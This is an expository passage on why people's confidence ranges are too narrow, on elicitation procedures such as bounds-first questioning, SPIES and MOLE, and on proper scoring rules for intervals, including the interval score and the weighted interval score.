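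Soll and Klayman found that noise contributed, but that the main cause was bias. In some cases, ranges were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. Under a normal curve, 80% ranges that narrow, with no noise, would contain the truth 39% of the time, which is also the hit rate of the single ranges. The separate limits' hit rate of 57% corresponds to about 62% of the necessary width.

The test assumes a particular shape for people's beliefs, because two limits alone don't determine an expected error. It is also sensitive to a few huge misses, which raise the average actual error. Neither weakness seems large enough to turn a ratio of 0.4 into 1.

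### Small samples from memory

The noise test shows that ranges are biased, but not why. In *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, Hansson, Juslin and Winman propose that people think of a few similar cases and assume they represent all such cases. This can make ranges too narrow even if the cases they remember are a fair sample.

Suppose someone estimates the height of an unfamiliar skyscraper by recalling the heights of four others and using the lowest and highest as her limits. If all five buildings are random draws from the same population, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from shortest to tallest. It has a two in five chance of being the shortest or the tallest, and so of falling outside her range, which leaves a 60% chance that the range contains its height. In general, the lowest and highest of n cases have a chance of (n − 1)/(n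 + 1) of enclosing the next one. She would need to recall 19 buildings to reach 90%.

Probability questions don't produce the same bias. If someone asks her how likely the skyscraper is to exceed 200 metres, she can answer with the share of remembered buildings taller than 200 metres. With four buildings, this answer is crude but right on average. The theory thus explains why people are often better at judging probabilities than at producing ranges.

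It may also explain why Budescu and Du found no such difference. They gave participants identical information about each stock for both tasks, so participants had less need to search their memory for comparable cases. Pitz similarly suggested that people judge their uncertainty by how many routes to an answer they can think of, so someone who knows little about a topic finds only one route and trusts it too much.

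Small samples explain less well why people hardly widen their ranges when the stated confidence level rises from 75% to 99%. Someone who has already based her range on the most extreme cases she remembers has no more cases to use, but she could still widen it to allow for cases she has forgotten.

### Trading accuracy for informativeness

Ranges also have to be useful to the people who hear them. An editor who says that a novel will sell between ten copies and ten million is almost certainly right, but her publisher learns nothing. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster argue that people weigh accuracy against informativeness when deciding how precise to be. They examined this trade-off in three studies where participants ranked estimates by preference.

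A simple formula in the spirit of their account shows what the trade-off does to ranges. Let a range's penalty be the distance from its middle to the truth, divided by its width, plus a weight w times the natural logarithm of the width. The first term makes it costly to miss by a lot relative to the precision claimed, and the second makes vagueness costly. If D is the distance the forecaster expects, the best width is D/w. For a normal belief:

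| Weight on informativeness (w) | Probability inside the best range |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 89% |
| 1/2 | 58% |
| 1 | 31% |

The formula does not include the stated confidence level, so someone who answers this way gives the same range whether the question asks for 50% or 99%. Her range gets wider only if she expects to make larger errors.

Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found direct signs of the trade-off by letting people choose how precise their answers should be. In their model, people want an answer that is both informative enough and likely enough to be right. People who know a lot can usually find one, but those who know little often can't. In the experiments, they tended to give an informative answer even when their confidence in it fell below their own standard. They could avoid doing so when "don't know" was an option. In most experiments on ranges, participants must give limits for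 every question, so those who know little face the same problem.

### Can a narrow range be reasonable?

The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern build on this trade-off to argue that overprecision in these experiments is not good evidence of irrational confidence, because people may be giving sensible guesses instead of reporting the limits of what they believe. A friend who asks when you will arrive for dinner wants to hear "around half past five", even if your true 90% range runs from five o'clock to eight.

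Three findings suggest that people's ranges don't reflect their actual beliefs. First, people give ranges of similar width at very different confidence levels, which would imply oddly shaped probability distributions if the ranges were sincere. Second, the format of the question changes how often the ranges contain the truth, as it did in Soll and Klayman's experiment. Third, people don't seem to believe their own ranges. In one study, participants gave ten 90% ranges and then estimated how many contained the truth. Had they believed their ranges, they would have said nine, but the average estimate was about six.

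The last finding is the strongest, because it compares people's ranges with their own beliefs and does not depend on how much they know. The format effect gives weaker support. On Dorst and Mandelkern's account, a question such as "How confident are you that the figure is above 60 million?" removes the pressure to be precise, because an answer of 95% rules out no more alternatives than an answer of 50%. That explanation fits questions about probabilities, but it fits Soll and Klayman's separate limits less well, since a person can still make a limit more informative by moving it closer to the best guess. The separate limits also missed the truth 43% of the time when they should have missed 20%, so much of the overprecision remained.

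A narrow range may be useful in everyday conversation, but the experimenters asked for 90% ranges. A participant who understands that instruction and gives a 60% range has made a mistake.

Dorst replies, first, that most experiments give people no reason to follow the instruction. Paying for hits encourages enormous ranges, and paying for narrow ranges encourages tiny ones. Paying for an overall hit rate of 90% is no better, because a participant can give nine ranges from zero to infinity and one that is sure to miss. Second, a habit can be reasonable even if it causes errors in a laboratory. People asked to name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed often blurt out the word instead, but nobody concludes from this that reading automatically is a bad habit.

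The interval score offers a practical answer to the argument about incentives, because it rewards an honest central range. Dorst accepts that incentives for honest ranges should make a difference if his account is right, and that people who stayed overprecise under them would be failing at least in that local sense. Pickhardt and Wallace had already tried something similar by 1974. Some of their participants could earn course credit for good answers and some received feedback from a scoring rule, but neither changed the number of misses. This is evidence against Dorst's account but doesn't refute it, because course credit is a modest reward and an unfamiliar scoring rule may not change a lifelong habit.

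The reply about habits is a better defence of people's general good sense than of their ranges. If an engineer needs the 95% quantile of a flood's height and an expert gives a conversational range instead, the engineer will build the wall too low, whatever the expert's reasons.

There is also evidence of overprecision from experiments that don't ask for a range. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, Mannes and Moore varied the penalties for guessing too high or too low and measured how far people moved their best guesses. If guessing too low is penalized three times as heavily as guessing too high, the best answer is the 75% quantile, as with the publisher's print run. Under a normal curve, that is about 0.67 standard deviations above the median. Someone who raises her guess by 7 acts as if the standard deviation of her errors were about 10. If it is actually 20,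 she should have raised her guess by about 13.

Mannes and Moore found that people moved their guesses too little, given what they knew. They weren't asked for ranges, so they had no reason to narrow them for a listener's sake. The result could still have another cause, because people may know how uncertain they are but fail to work out how far the penalties for error should move their guesses.

Pitz's participants also acted as if they believed their narrow ranges. Six people divided each quantity's possible values into three parts they considered equally likely, and a few days later chose among bets on those parts. If they had privately believed in wider ranges than they reported, they should have avoided the middle part, but they strongly preferred it. Six people are too few to settle the question, but their bets conflict with the evidence from participants who expected only six of their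 ten ranges to be right.

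## Does giving the bounds first improve the answer?

A forecaster who settles on a best guess early may give too little thought to how wrong it could be. One possible remedy is a bounds-first procedure, in which people give a lowest and a highest plausible value before their best guess. Several widely used methods for collecting expert judgements work this way. Experiments offer only weak support for the order itself, and somewhat stronger support for other features of these methods.

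### The usual procedures

Suppose an ecologist has to estimate how many native plant species grow in a region. In the four-step procedure she answers these questions in turn:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest the number could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that your range contains the true number?

The three-point procedure leaves out the last question. Instead, the asker sets the confidence level in advance, for example at 80%. Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) compared the two procedures in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*.

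The fourth answer gives the probability that a phrase like "lowest realistic value" leaves unspecified. But each expert chooses her own probability, so an analyst who wants the same one for every range has to rescale the ranges.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) uses these questions in a group exercise. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, used the four-step version in a case study on natural resource management. Each expert answered individually, and the organisers combined the answers. The group discussed the results, and the experts could then update their figures. The combined second-round answers were the final estimate. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also puts the upper and lower limits before the best guess.

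The procedures have spread well beyond ecology. *Assessment of the Current Surveillance System for Human Leptospirosis in Ecuador* (2022) asked experts for a minimum, a maximum and then a best estimate of each figure it needed for a model of how well the country detects this bacterial disease.

The case for this order rests on four claims:

- A best guess given first acts as an anchor, so the bounds end up too close to it.
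- Thinking about extreme values brings more evidence to mind.
- The extra evidence makes the best guess more accurate.
- People find it easier to say how sure they are of an existing range than to build a range for a given confidence level.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. If only the last one is true, the confidence question is worth keeping, but the order of the other three questions doesn't matter.

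### Does a best guess pull the bounds inward?

Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, compared people who wrote down a best guess before giving a range with people who gave only a range. Other participants saw someone else's best guess, or thought of their own without writing it down. The table shows how often each group's ranges contained the true value for unfamiliar quantities, such as the area of Singapore.

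| Before giving a range, participants | Hit rate of 50% ranges | Hit rate of 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Made no guess | 35% | 34–35% |
| Made a silent guess | Not tested | 35% |
| Wrote down their own guess | 42–47% | 40–45% |
| Saw another person's guess | 27–33% | 31–35% |

People who wrote a best guess did best, although anchoring predicts that they would do worst. Block and Harper suggest that having to produce a number makes people notice how little they know. In the last experiment, some participants rated their ability to estimate each quantity on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 4.3 for people who had made no guess, 3.5 for those who had just written one and 5.1 for those who had seen someone else's.

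People who wrote a guess still gave ranges that were much too narrow. In one experiment, the top of their 90% ranges was typically 5.6 times the bottom, so the ranges extended a factor of about 2.4 either side of their geometric mean. On average, that mean was off from the truth by a factor of five.

These results are a good reason to write down a best guess, but they don't show whether it should come before or after the range, because nobody in the experiments gave theirs second.

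Bruza and colleagues made a similar comparison with 307 students, using questions about Australian football and general knowledge. Ranges were 38% to 80% wider when students gave a best guess first, depending on the topic and the students' expertise. The researchers think round numbers may be responsible. A student who thinks in hundreds might give a range of 100 to 200. If she has already given 100 as her best guess, she may want a lower number for her lower bound and say 0 to 200. In that case the range is wider because of how she rounds, which doesn't show that she has a better sense of her own uncertainty.

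They expected this effect to be weaker among experts, who use fewer round numbers, and that this would make anchoring easier to see. Both groups gave wider ranges after making a best guess. The increase looked larger among the less expert students, but the difference was significant in only one of two statistical tests.

Professionals may behave differently from the students. Heywood-Smith, Welsh and Begg (2008), in *Cognitive Errors in Estimation*, gave 56 oil and gas staff technical scenarios like those they might meet in their jobs and asked for 80% ranges. Giving a best guess first made the staff more overconfident, as Tversky and Kahneman had predicted. Expertise on the specific quantities was unrelated to how susceptible people were to this effect, so it is unclear why the staff differed from the students.

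Seeing another person's guess is a clearer danger. In Block and Harper's experiments, the geometric means of people's ranges correlated at about 0.4 to 0.5 with the guesses they had seen. Among the oil and gas staff, outside numbers could shift the whole range up or down. Experts in a group should therefore answer individually before they see each other's figures, whether they give the bounds or the point estimate first.

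### Does thinking about extremes bring up more evidence?

Researchers can't see what people recall, so the evidence is indirect. Soll and Klayman found that people's ranges contain the truth more often when they set the two limits separately. In *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) had one group give both limits, another give only lower limits and a third give only upper limits. The ranges were wider when the two limits came from different groups. One would expect this if each limit, considered by itself, brings its own evidence to mind.

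Another, simpler explanation is that someone who gives only one limit never sees how wide the range is, and so feels less pressure to keep it narrow enough to be informative.

Welsh and Begg (2018), in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, tried two prompts to test whether thinking about extremes is enough to improve people's ranges. In one experiment, 31 students estimated the number of circles on a screen by giving a minimum and a maximum. The software then showed them values 40% below their minimum and 40% above their maximum, described these as earlier participants' answers, and let them revise. Fewer than 30% of their ranges contained the true number, about the same as without the prompt.

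With the other, more demanding prompt, participants gave a range for a factual question, supposed that the truth lay outside it, said which side it was more likely to be on, and then revised their limits. Their hit rate was 39%, compared with 37% for a group that skipped this exercise. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

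### Is it easier to choose the confidence level afterwards?

Teigen and Jørgensen found that people were less overprecise when they assigned their own confidence level to a range than when they had to produce a 90% range. As the title of their paper suggests, people can give a "90% range" and be only about half sure of it, and asking for their confidence reveals that doubt.

Speirs‐Bridge and colleagues found a similar benefit among experts, who were less overconfident with the four-step procedure than with the three-point one. The effect was medium-sized across the studies. Both procedures put the bounds before the best guess, so the comparison supports adding the confidence question but doesn't test whether the order matters.

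Asking people how confident they are in a range reduces overconfidence mainly because they then claim less certainty for it. The range itself can stay as narrow as before. In Welsh and Begg's study, 20 people gave a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value for each of 15 factual questions, then rated their confidence in each range. Taken literally, a range from minimum to maximum should always contain the truth, but only 37% of theirs did, a gap of 63 points. Measured against their average confidence of 67%, the gap was 30 points.

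That is a large improvement for one extra question, although a 30-point gap is still serious. Also, an engineer who needs a 90% range and hears "I'm 67% sure of this range" knows that the range is too narrow but not where the wider limits should be.

### The direct test of the order

In 2020, Mandel, Collins, Risko and Fugelsang published three experiments in which they randomly assigned people to give a best guess either before or after their other answers. Everyone gave the same four kinds of answer to each question, so only the order differed. The bounds-first group gave a lowest value, a highest value, a confidence level between 50% and 100%, and then a best guess. This order differs slightly from the usual four-step procedure, in which the confidence level comes after the best guess.

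The participants were American and Canadian adults recruited online. Each answered 18 questions whose answers were percentages. Six asked about facts that people could look up, such as the percentage of an adult's bones that are in the head. The other twelve were about fellow participants, to guard against cheating. Six of these asked what share knew a particular fact, and six asked what share had done something, such as petting a cat in the past three days.

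The researchers analysed data from 550 people. They measured the average error of the best guesses in percentage points, and rescaled the ranges to 80% confidence before counting how many contained the true value.

| Experiment | People | Error, best guess first | Error, bounds first | Hit rate, best guess first | Hit rate, bounds first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 179 | 22.1 | 20.5 | 62.4% | 67.6% |
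| 1b | 217 | 21.6 | 19.7 | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| 2 | 154 | 21.5 | 20.1 | 60.5% | 64.3% |

The researchers tested whether order affected the error of best guesses for each of the three kinds of question in each experiment, and found no significant effect in eight of the nine tests. The exception was in experiment 1b, where the bounds-first group's error was 3.8 points lower on the question about what other participants knew. Order also had no significant effect on the width of the ranges, people's confidence in them or their calibration. Averaged over both orders, the 80% ranges contained the truth 62% to 67% of the time, so the procedure had plenty of overprecision to correct.

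Eight of the nine comparisons failed to detect a benefit, but that is weaker evidence against one than it seems. The bounds-first group had the smaller error in all nine, and its overall error was 7% to 9% lower in each experiment. Pooling the experiments gave a benefit of about 0.29 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.45). An experiment with 90 people in each group would detect an effect of that size only about half the time. The results therefore fit a small real benefit better than none.

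The researchers' exclusions make even this small benefit less certain. More than 1,300 people completed the experiments, but the researchers left over half out of the analysis. Many had failed attention checks, and others had given too many incoherent answers, such as a best guess outside their own range. That left 291 people who had given a best guess first and 259 who had given bounds first. The difference in group size could easily be chance. But people who gave incoherent answers also scored lower on a reasoning test, so if the bounds-first order led more of the weaker participants to answer incoherently, removing them would have made the bounds-first group look more accurate.

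The correlation between the accuracy of people's ranges and the accuracy of their best guesses was slightly weaker in the bounds-first group (0.34 compared with 0.40), though the difference was not significant. This also counts against the idea that thinking about bounds improves the best guess. If it did, people with better ranges should tend to have better best guesses too, especially when they give the ranges first.

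The experiments did not cover three important cases. The first is experts, for whom Speirs‐Bridge and colleagues found the four-step procedure useful and for whom a first guess may be a stronger anchor. The second is open-ended quantities. Everyone answered with a slider from 0% to 100%, so both groups could see the extremes before they started. Someone estimating the number of bacteria in a pond sees no such limits and can be wrong by a factor of a thousand, which leaves far more room for bounds to improve the guess. The third is hard bounds, which nobody had to work out. The "lowest plausible value" is a judgement, whereas a forecaster who first works out that a candidate cannot get fewer than 31,000 votes can rule out any best guess below that number.

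The researchers themselves note that the full procedure takes extra time because it adds three answers to every best guess. Other uses of that time can improve accuracy more. Mandel and two other colleagues had earlier asked people for four logically related probabilities and adjusted the answers to obey the rules of probability. Accuracy improved by 0.96 standard deviations, more than three times the pooled effect of order. However, that method applies to probabilities and wouldn't help someone estimate the cost of a bridge. When a decision needs a range anyway, the extra answers add no work, and putting them first may improve the best guess slightly.

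### Averaging one person's guesses

Asking for bounds is one way to make people reconsider a question. A more direct way is to ask for a second estimate and average it with the first, which helps if the errors partly cancel. If both estimates have the same root mean squared error and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging multiplies the root mean squared error by √((1 + r)/2). With n such estimates, the multiplier is √(r + (1 − r)/n).

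| Correlation between errors | Reduction in error from 2 guesses | Reduction from 10 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 8% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 26% |

Even ten guesses help little if the person keeps making the same mistake. The second guess has to draw on different information, and waiting is one way to achieve this. Herzog and Hertwig tested another in 2009. They told people to imagine that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and guess again. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than the average from people who had just guessed twice.

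Welsh and Begg tested whether spacing out repeated estimates helps, using displays of 100 to 300 circles. In one condition, people gave a range for the same display ten times in a row. In another, they saw 30 other displays between the ten repeats. Averaging the midpoints of the ten ranges gave a mean error of 31% without spacing and 23.5% with it. Answering 200 every time without looking would give a mean error of about 29%. The spaced version took 17 minutes and the other about four, so spacing is impractical for a long list of questions.

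### Splitting the scale into bins

Some methods don't ask for limits. In SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates), the asker divides all possible values into bins and the forecaster gives each bin a probability, so that the total is 100%. The asker can then calculate a range at any confidence level. Haran, Moore and Morewedge introduced the method in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010). They found that 90% ranges calculated from the bins were wider than ranges people gave directly, and contained the truth more often. This advantage did not depend on how wide the bins were. People who had used the bins also considered a broader range of values when they later gave ordinary ranges.

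Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the bins caused some of the improvement. A person who sees eight bins may feel obliged to assign some probability to each, even those she considers impossible.

For example, suppose a football fan gives a team a 60% chance of scoring 19 to 24 points, a 20% chance of 13 to 18 and a 20% chance of 25 to 30. If she spreads the probability evenly within each bin, her 90% range is 15 points wide. Now suppose she puts 3% in each of five other bins (0–6, 7–12, 31–36, 37–42, and 43 or more) and reduces the original three in proportion. Her calculated range grows to 28 points, although her beliefs haven't changed.

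Hu and Simmons therefore measured confidence in the same way for everyone. In one of their ten studies, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. The researchers then randomly assigned them to fill in eight bins, give a 90% range or do neither. Afterwards, everyone said how likely their prediction was to be within five points of the actual score. They also chose between taking 20 cents for certain and betting on their prediction for a chance to win 40 cents.

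The researchers expected bins to reduce confidence. Across the ten studies, filling them in usually made people more confident and sometimes had no effect. Whether the bins came before or after the best guess made no difference. The researchers concluded that allocating probabilities reinforces what people already believe. In a further study, they failed to reproduce the effect on later ordinary ranges.

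These findings don't show that ranges calculated from bins are worse than ranges people give directly. People's confidence that the truth is close to their best guess depends on the middle of their distribution, while a 90% range depends on the tails. A fan could become surer that the score will be within five points of her guess and still assign more probability to extreme scores. An analyst who wants ranges that contain the truth more often may find bins useful even if much of the extra width is an artefact. But that width would then depend partly on the bins the analyst chose, and no one should take it as a sign that the forecaster has become more cautious.

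### Choosing between pairs of values

In Welsh and Begg's More-Or-Less Elicitation, or MOLE, people choose between values instead of stating their own estimates. A computer starts with a very wide range and draws two values from it at random. The person chooses the one she thinks is closer to the truth and gives her confidence, from 50% to 100%. If she is certain, the computer removes everything on the far side of the midpoint between the two values. For example, someone who is sure that the truth is closer to 100 than to 200 has ruled out every value above 150. After ten choices, the remaining values form her range.

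The computer also calculates a best guess. If she chooses 200 over 100 with 70% confidence, it records a guess of 170, which is 70% of the way from 100 to 200. It then averages the guesses from all the choices she was unsure about, leaving out pairs with values she later ruled out.

This design draws on several ideas behind bounds-first procedures. People start from extremes and work inwards. They see many values, so no single one should act as an anchor, and there was no sign that the first pair influenced the final best guess. The choices also produce repeated guesses without letting the person copy an earlier answer.

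The hit rates are less impressive given how wide the ranges were. In the first circle experiment, about 85% of MOLE ranges contained the truth, compared with fewer than 30% for three ways of asking directly. But the MOLE ranges averaged 264 circles wide. The true number was always between 100 and 300, so a fixed range covering just those 200 circles would have been right every time.

The evidence on best guesses is mixed. In that experiment, MOLE's guesses correlated with the truth at 0.64, while the other methods' guesses had almost no correlation with it. But the direct answers were so poor that the students may have been unmotivated. In the experiment with repeated displays, MOLE's mean error was 22.4%, almost the same as the 23.5% from spaced repeats, but MOLE took three minutes instead of 17. Much of its benefit may therefore come from averaging several fairly independent guesses.

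On factual questions, best guesses made with MOLE were typically no better than those of people who gave a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value. The median error was 54% with MOLE and 48% for the other group. But MOLE produced fewer very large errors, so its mean error was much lower (86% compared with 200%).

The starting ranges probably explain some of that advantage. For five of the fifteen questions, the range ran from zero to exactly twice the true answer, which put the truth in the middle. Someone who chose at random and always reported 50% confidence would have been within 13% of the truth about two times in three. For another five, the range stopped at five times the true answer, so very high guesses were impossible. The answers to the last five were percentages, so everyone had the same natural limits. On those, MOLE's overconfidence was about 20 points, similar to the 18 and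 25 for the two direct methods.

Welsh and Begg avoided this problem by asking 158 oil industry staff to forecast prices, share values and weather 7 and 28 days ahead, so nobody knew the answers yet. MOLE's ranges contained the outcome 17 to 27 percentage points more often than the ranges people gave directly. The study did not compare the ranges' widths or collect best guesses, so it supports using MOLE to get ranges that are more likely to contain the outcome, but does not show whether MOLE improves best guesses.

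Someone still has to choose the starting range. For silver prices, the researchers gave some American participants a range too narrow to include the true price, so no answer they chose could have captured it. When a hard bound exists, it is the safest place to start.

### A procedure the evidence supports

The best-supported features can be combined in a procedure that needs no special software:

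1. **Write down the hard bounds and the range of past outcomes.** These stop the forecaster from ruling out values too early or including impossible ones.
2. **Have each forecaster answer alone.** Other people's guesses shift ranges and can make forecasters more confident in their own ability.
3. **Ask for the lower and upper limits separately.** Give each one a probability, such as a 5% chance that the truth is lower.
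4. **Ask for a written best guess.** Say whether it should be the median or the mean. Asking after the limits may make it slightly more accurate, and avoids the anchoring found among oil and gas staff.
5. **Ask how likely the range is to contain the truth.** If the answer is 70% and the decision needs a 90% range, ask the forecaster to widen it until the two match. Winman, Hansson and Juslin had promising results with this kind of adjustment in 2004.
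6. **For important questions, ask for another best guess later.** Have the forecaster assume that the first was wrong and explain why, then average the two.

No experiment has tested this whole sequence, and the benefits of the individual steps may not add together. The confidence question in step five has better support than the order of steps three and four, so a forecaster who has already given a best guess doesn't need to start again.

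## The interval score and the ranges it can reward

Rewarding a range only for containing the true value, or only for being narrow, distorts the forecaster's answer, so the interval score combines the two. It adds the range's width to a penalty proportional to how far the true value falls outside the range, and lower scores are better. If the penalty rate matches the stated confidence level, a forecaster gets her best expected score by giving her honest central range.

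### How to calculate the score

Call the ends of the range l and u, the true value y, and the stated level 1 − α, so that α is 0.1 for a 90% range. The interval score is then:

- u − l, if the truth is inside the range
- (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y), if the truth is below it
- (u − l) + (2/α) × (y − u), if the truth is above it

Lower scores are better. For a 90% range, the penalty rate, 2/α, is 20, so missing by one unit adds as much to the score as 20 units of extra width. The rate is only 4 for a 50% range, because a forecaster who claims less certainty should miss more often.

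Suppose a forecaster gives 84 to 116 as her 90% range. She scores 32 if the true value is inside it, 52 if it is 117, and 112 if it is 120.

Gneiting and Raftery trace the score to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972. The meteorologists Hamill and Wilks used an equivalent score for 50% ranges in 1995 and said they saw no obvious way to game it. Gneiting and Raftery proved that the score is proper, which explains why Hamill and Wilks saw none.

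### Why the honest range does best

Suppose the forecaster raises the upper end of her 90% range by 0.01. The extra width always adds 0.01 to her penalty. If the truth lies above the range, her miss also shrinks by 0.01, which takes 0.20 off the penalty. The expected reduction is therefore 0.20 times the chance that the truth lies above the range.

If she puts that chance at 8%, raising the upper end reduces her expected penalty by 0.016 and adds 0.01 to her score for width, so she should raise it. If she puts it at 2%, the expected penalty falls by only 0.004, so she should lower the upper end instead. The two amounts are equal at 5%, so her best upper end is her 95% quantile. By the same reasoning, her best lower end is her 5% quantile. For any stated level, the best range leaves a chance of α/2 of a miss on each side.

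This argument doesn't depend on the shape of her belief. Suppose, for example, that her belief follows a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The table shows what she should expect from various answers if she is asked for a 90% range.

| Range she gives | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 110 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 53.3 |
| 87.2 to 112.8 (her 80% range) | 25.6 | 18.9 | 44.6 |
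| 83.6 to 116.4 (her honest 90% range) | 32.9 | 8.4 | 41.3 |
| 80.4 to 119.6 (her 95% range) | 39.2 | 3.8 | 43.0 |
| 75 to 125 | 50.0 | 0.8 | 50.8 |
| 76.7 to 113.4 (holds 90%, but off-centre) | 36.7 | 9.0 | 45.7 |

The range in the last row also has a 90% chance of containing the truth, but it leaves 1% below and 9% above. It scores worse than the central range because the interval score rewards two particular quantiles, not just the right total probability. Penalizing misses above and below at different rates would reward a different pair.

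Small errors in a range raise the expected score much less than large ones do. For example, giving the 95% range instead of the 90% range raises it by only about 4%, so a few dozen questions are rarely enough to show who is slightly too cautious.

The score also depends on how much the forecaster knows. If her standard deviation were 5 instead of 10, her honest range would have an expected score of about 20.6. A better-informed forecast should score better because it is more useful, but this means scores are only comparable between people who answered the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that the usual correction for difficulty, which compares a forecaster's average score with that of a reference forecast, generally makes a proper score improper.

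*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) notes that the score singles out the honest range only if the forecaster's belief has a finite mean. Her belief about the unfinished bridge does not, because she gives it an 8% chance of never opening. If she gives "never" as the upper end, the width is infinite, and if she gives any date, she has an 8% chance of an infinite penalty, so every answer has the same infinite expected score. The asker can fix this by counting any opening after, say, 2040, or no opening at all, as 2040. This keeps every score finite but no longer distinguishes between a late opening and none.

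### A correct hit rate and a narrow width

It may seem simpler to check a forecaster's hit rate and then prefer whoever has the narrowest ranges. Gneiting and Raftery ran a simulation that shows what can go wrong. They generated 100,000 steps of a random process in which each new value follows a normal curve, but the standard deviation of that curve changes from step to step. They compared three ways of producing 95% ranges:

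| How the ranges are set | Hit rate | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest range for each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| The same range every time | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Narrowest on average for a 95% hit rate | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

All three methods have the right hit rate, and the last has the narrowest ranges on average. Its ranges are too narrow when the process is volatile, where raising the hit rate takes more width, and slightly too wide in calm periods, which makes up for the extra misses. When the standard deviation is 5, for example, its ranges extend only 0.88 standard deviations either side of the centre, compared with 1.96 for a true 95% range. Above a standard deviation of 7.36, they shrink to a single point. Someone relying on these ranges would get the least warning when the uncertainty was greatest. The interval score penalizes this,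 because misses in volatile periods tend to be large.

Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) identify another weakness of judging ranges by hit rate first and width second in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*. In its strict form, this rule gives an infinite expected penalty to any forecaster whose ranges are even slightly less likely to contain the truth than claimed, so it can't rank two forecasters who both fall short, as human forecasters usually do.

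### Scoring ratios instead of differences

The ordinary interval score works badly when the top of a range is many times the bottom. The first editor's 90% range for a novel's sales is 1,000 to 100,000 copies, and her expected score is about 214,000. If she gives 1 copy as the lower end instead, her expected score rises by only about 620, or 0.3%. Almost all of the score comes from the upper end, so she has little reason to think about the lower one.

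Garrabrant (2018), in *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals*, recommends measuring both the width and the miss on a logarithmic scale. The width becomes ln(u/l), and the miss becomes ln(y/u) if the true value y is above the range or ln(l/y) if it is below. The penalty rate stays the same.

The editor's range then has a width of ln 100, or about 4.6. Sales of 200,000 copies would be double her upper end, so the penalty would be 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9. Sales of 500 copies, half her lower end, would bring the same penalty. Her expected score is about 5.8 if she is honest, but it now more than doubles, to about 12.1, if she carelessly gives 1 copy as the lower end.

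The logarithmic score rewards the same 5% and 95% quantiles as the ordinary one, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the possible values. It also doesn't depend on units, so a range in grams gets the same score as the equivalent range in tonnes. The asker can therefore average scores for bridge costs, book sales and populations without the largest numbers dominating the average.

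In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Blake Riley pointed out that the logarithmic version can't handle negative values and is too sensitive near zero. It can't score a forecast if the oil price turns out to be minus $37.63. If a forecaster predicts 1 to 10 defects in a batch and there are none, her penalty is infinite.

A logarithmic scale also makes little sense for quantities without a natural zero, such as dates. The range from 1700 to 1800 has a logarithmic width of about 0.06, but about 0.37 if the dates are measured in years before 2026. The honest range is the same either way, but the choice of starting point changes how much the question counts in an average.

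Any increasing function can replace the logarithm, provided the expected score stays finite, and other choices can avoid some of these problems. The inverse hyperbolic sine, for example, accepts negative numbers and is nearly linear around zero and nearly logarithmic for large values. The asker still has to decide how far from zero the nearly linear range extends, and should do so before seeing any forecasts.

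In statistics, a "confidence interval" is different from the ranges these scores reward. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures a fixed unknown value, such as the true average of a population, in 95% of repeated samples. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) distinguishes the two and assumes that only trivial proper scores exist for confidence intervals in the statistical sense.

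### Scoring several ranges at once

One range gives little information about the shape of a forecaster's belief. Forecasters can give more detail by reporting a median and several central ranges, for example at 50% and 90%. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) explain how to combine the scores for the median and the ranges into one number, the weighted interval score.

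The usual method multiplies each range's interval score by α/2. This cancels the penalty rate of 2/α, so a miss adds its distance from the range to the score at every level. Each unit of width adds α/2, which is 0.25 for a 50% range and 0.05 for a 90% range. The method then sums these weighted scores, adds half the absolute error of the median, and divides the result by the number of ranges plus one half.

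Suppose the forecaster whose forecast has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 reports her median and two ranges, and the true value turns out to be 112.

| What she reports | Interval score or absolute error | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 100 | 12.0 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| 50% range, 93.3 to 106.7 | 34.5 | 0.25 | 8.6 |
| 90% range, 83.6 to 116.4 | 32.9 | 0.05 | 1.6 |

The contributions add up to about 16.3, and dividing by 2.5 gives a weighted interval score of 6.5, in the same units as the forecast. If she had reported only her median, her score would have been its absolute error, 12. An organiser can therefore use the score to compare people who give ranges with people who give a single number.

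The weighted interval score is proper because each part is proper and the weights don't depend on the answers. It also separates into width and two penalties, one for forecasting too high and one for forecasting too low, so a forecaster can see why she did badly.

With many evenly spaced levels, it approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which scores the whole distribution. A forecast can be treated as a long list of yes/no questions: is the truth at most 90, at most 91, at most 92, and so on? The forecast distribution gives a probability for each, and the Brier score measures its squared error. Adding up these errors over every threshold, with ever finer steps, gives the CRPS.

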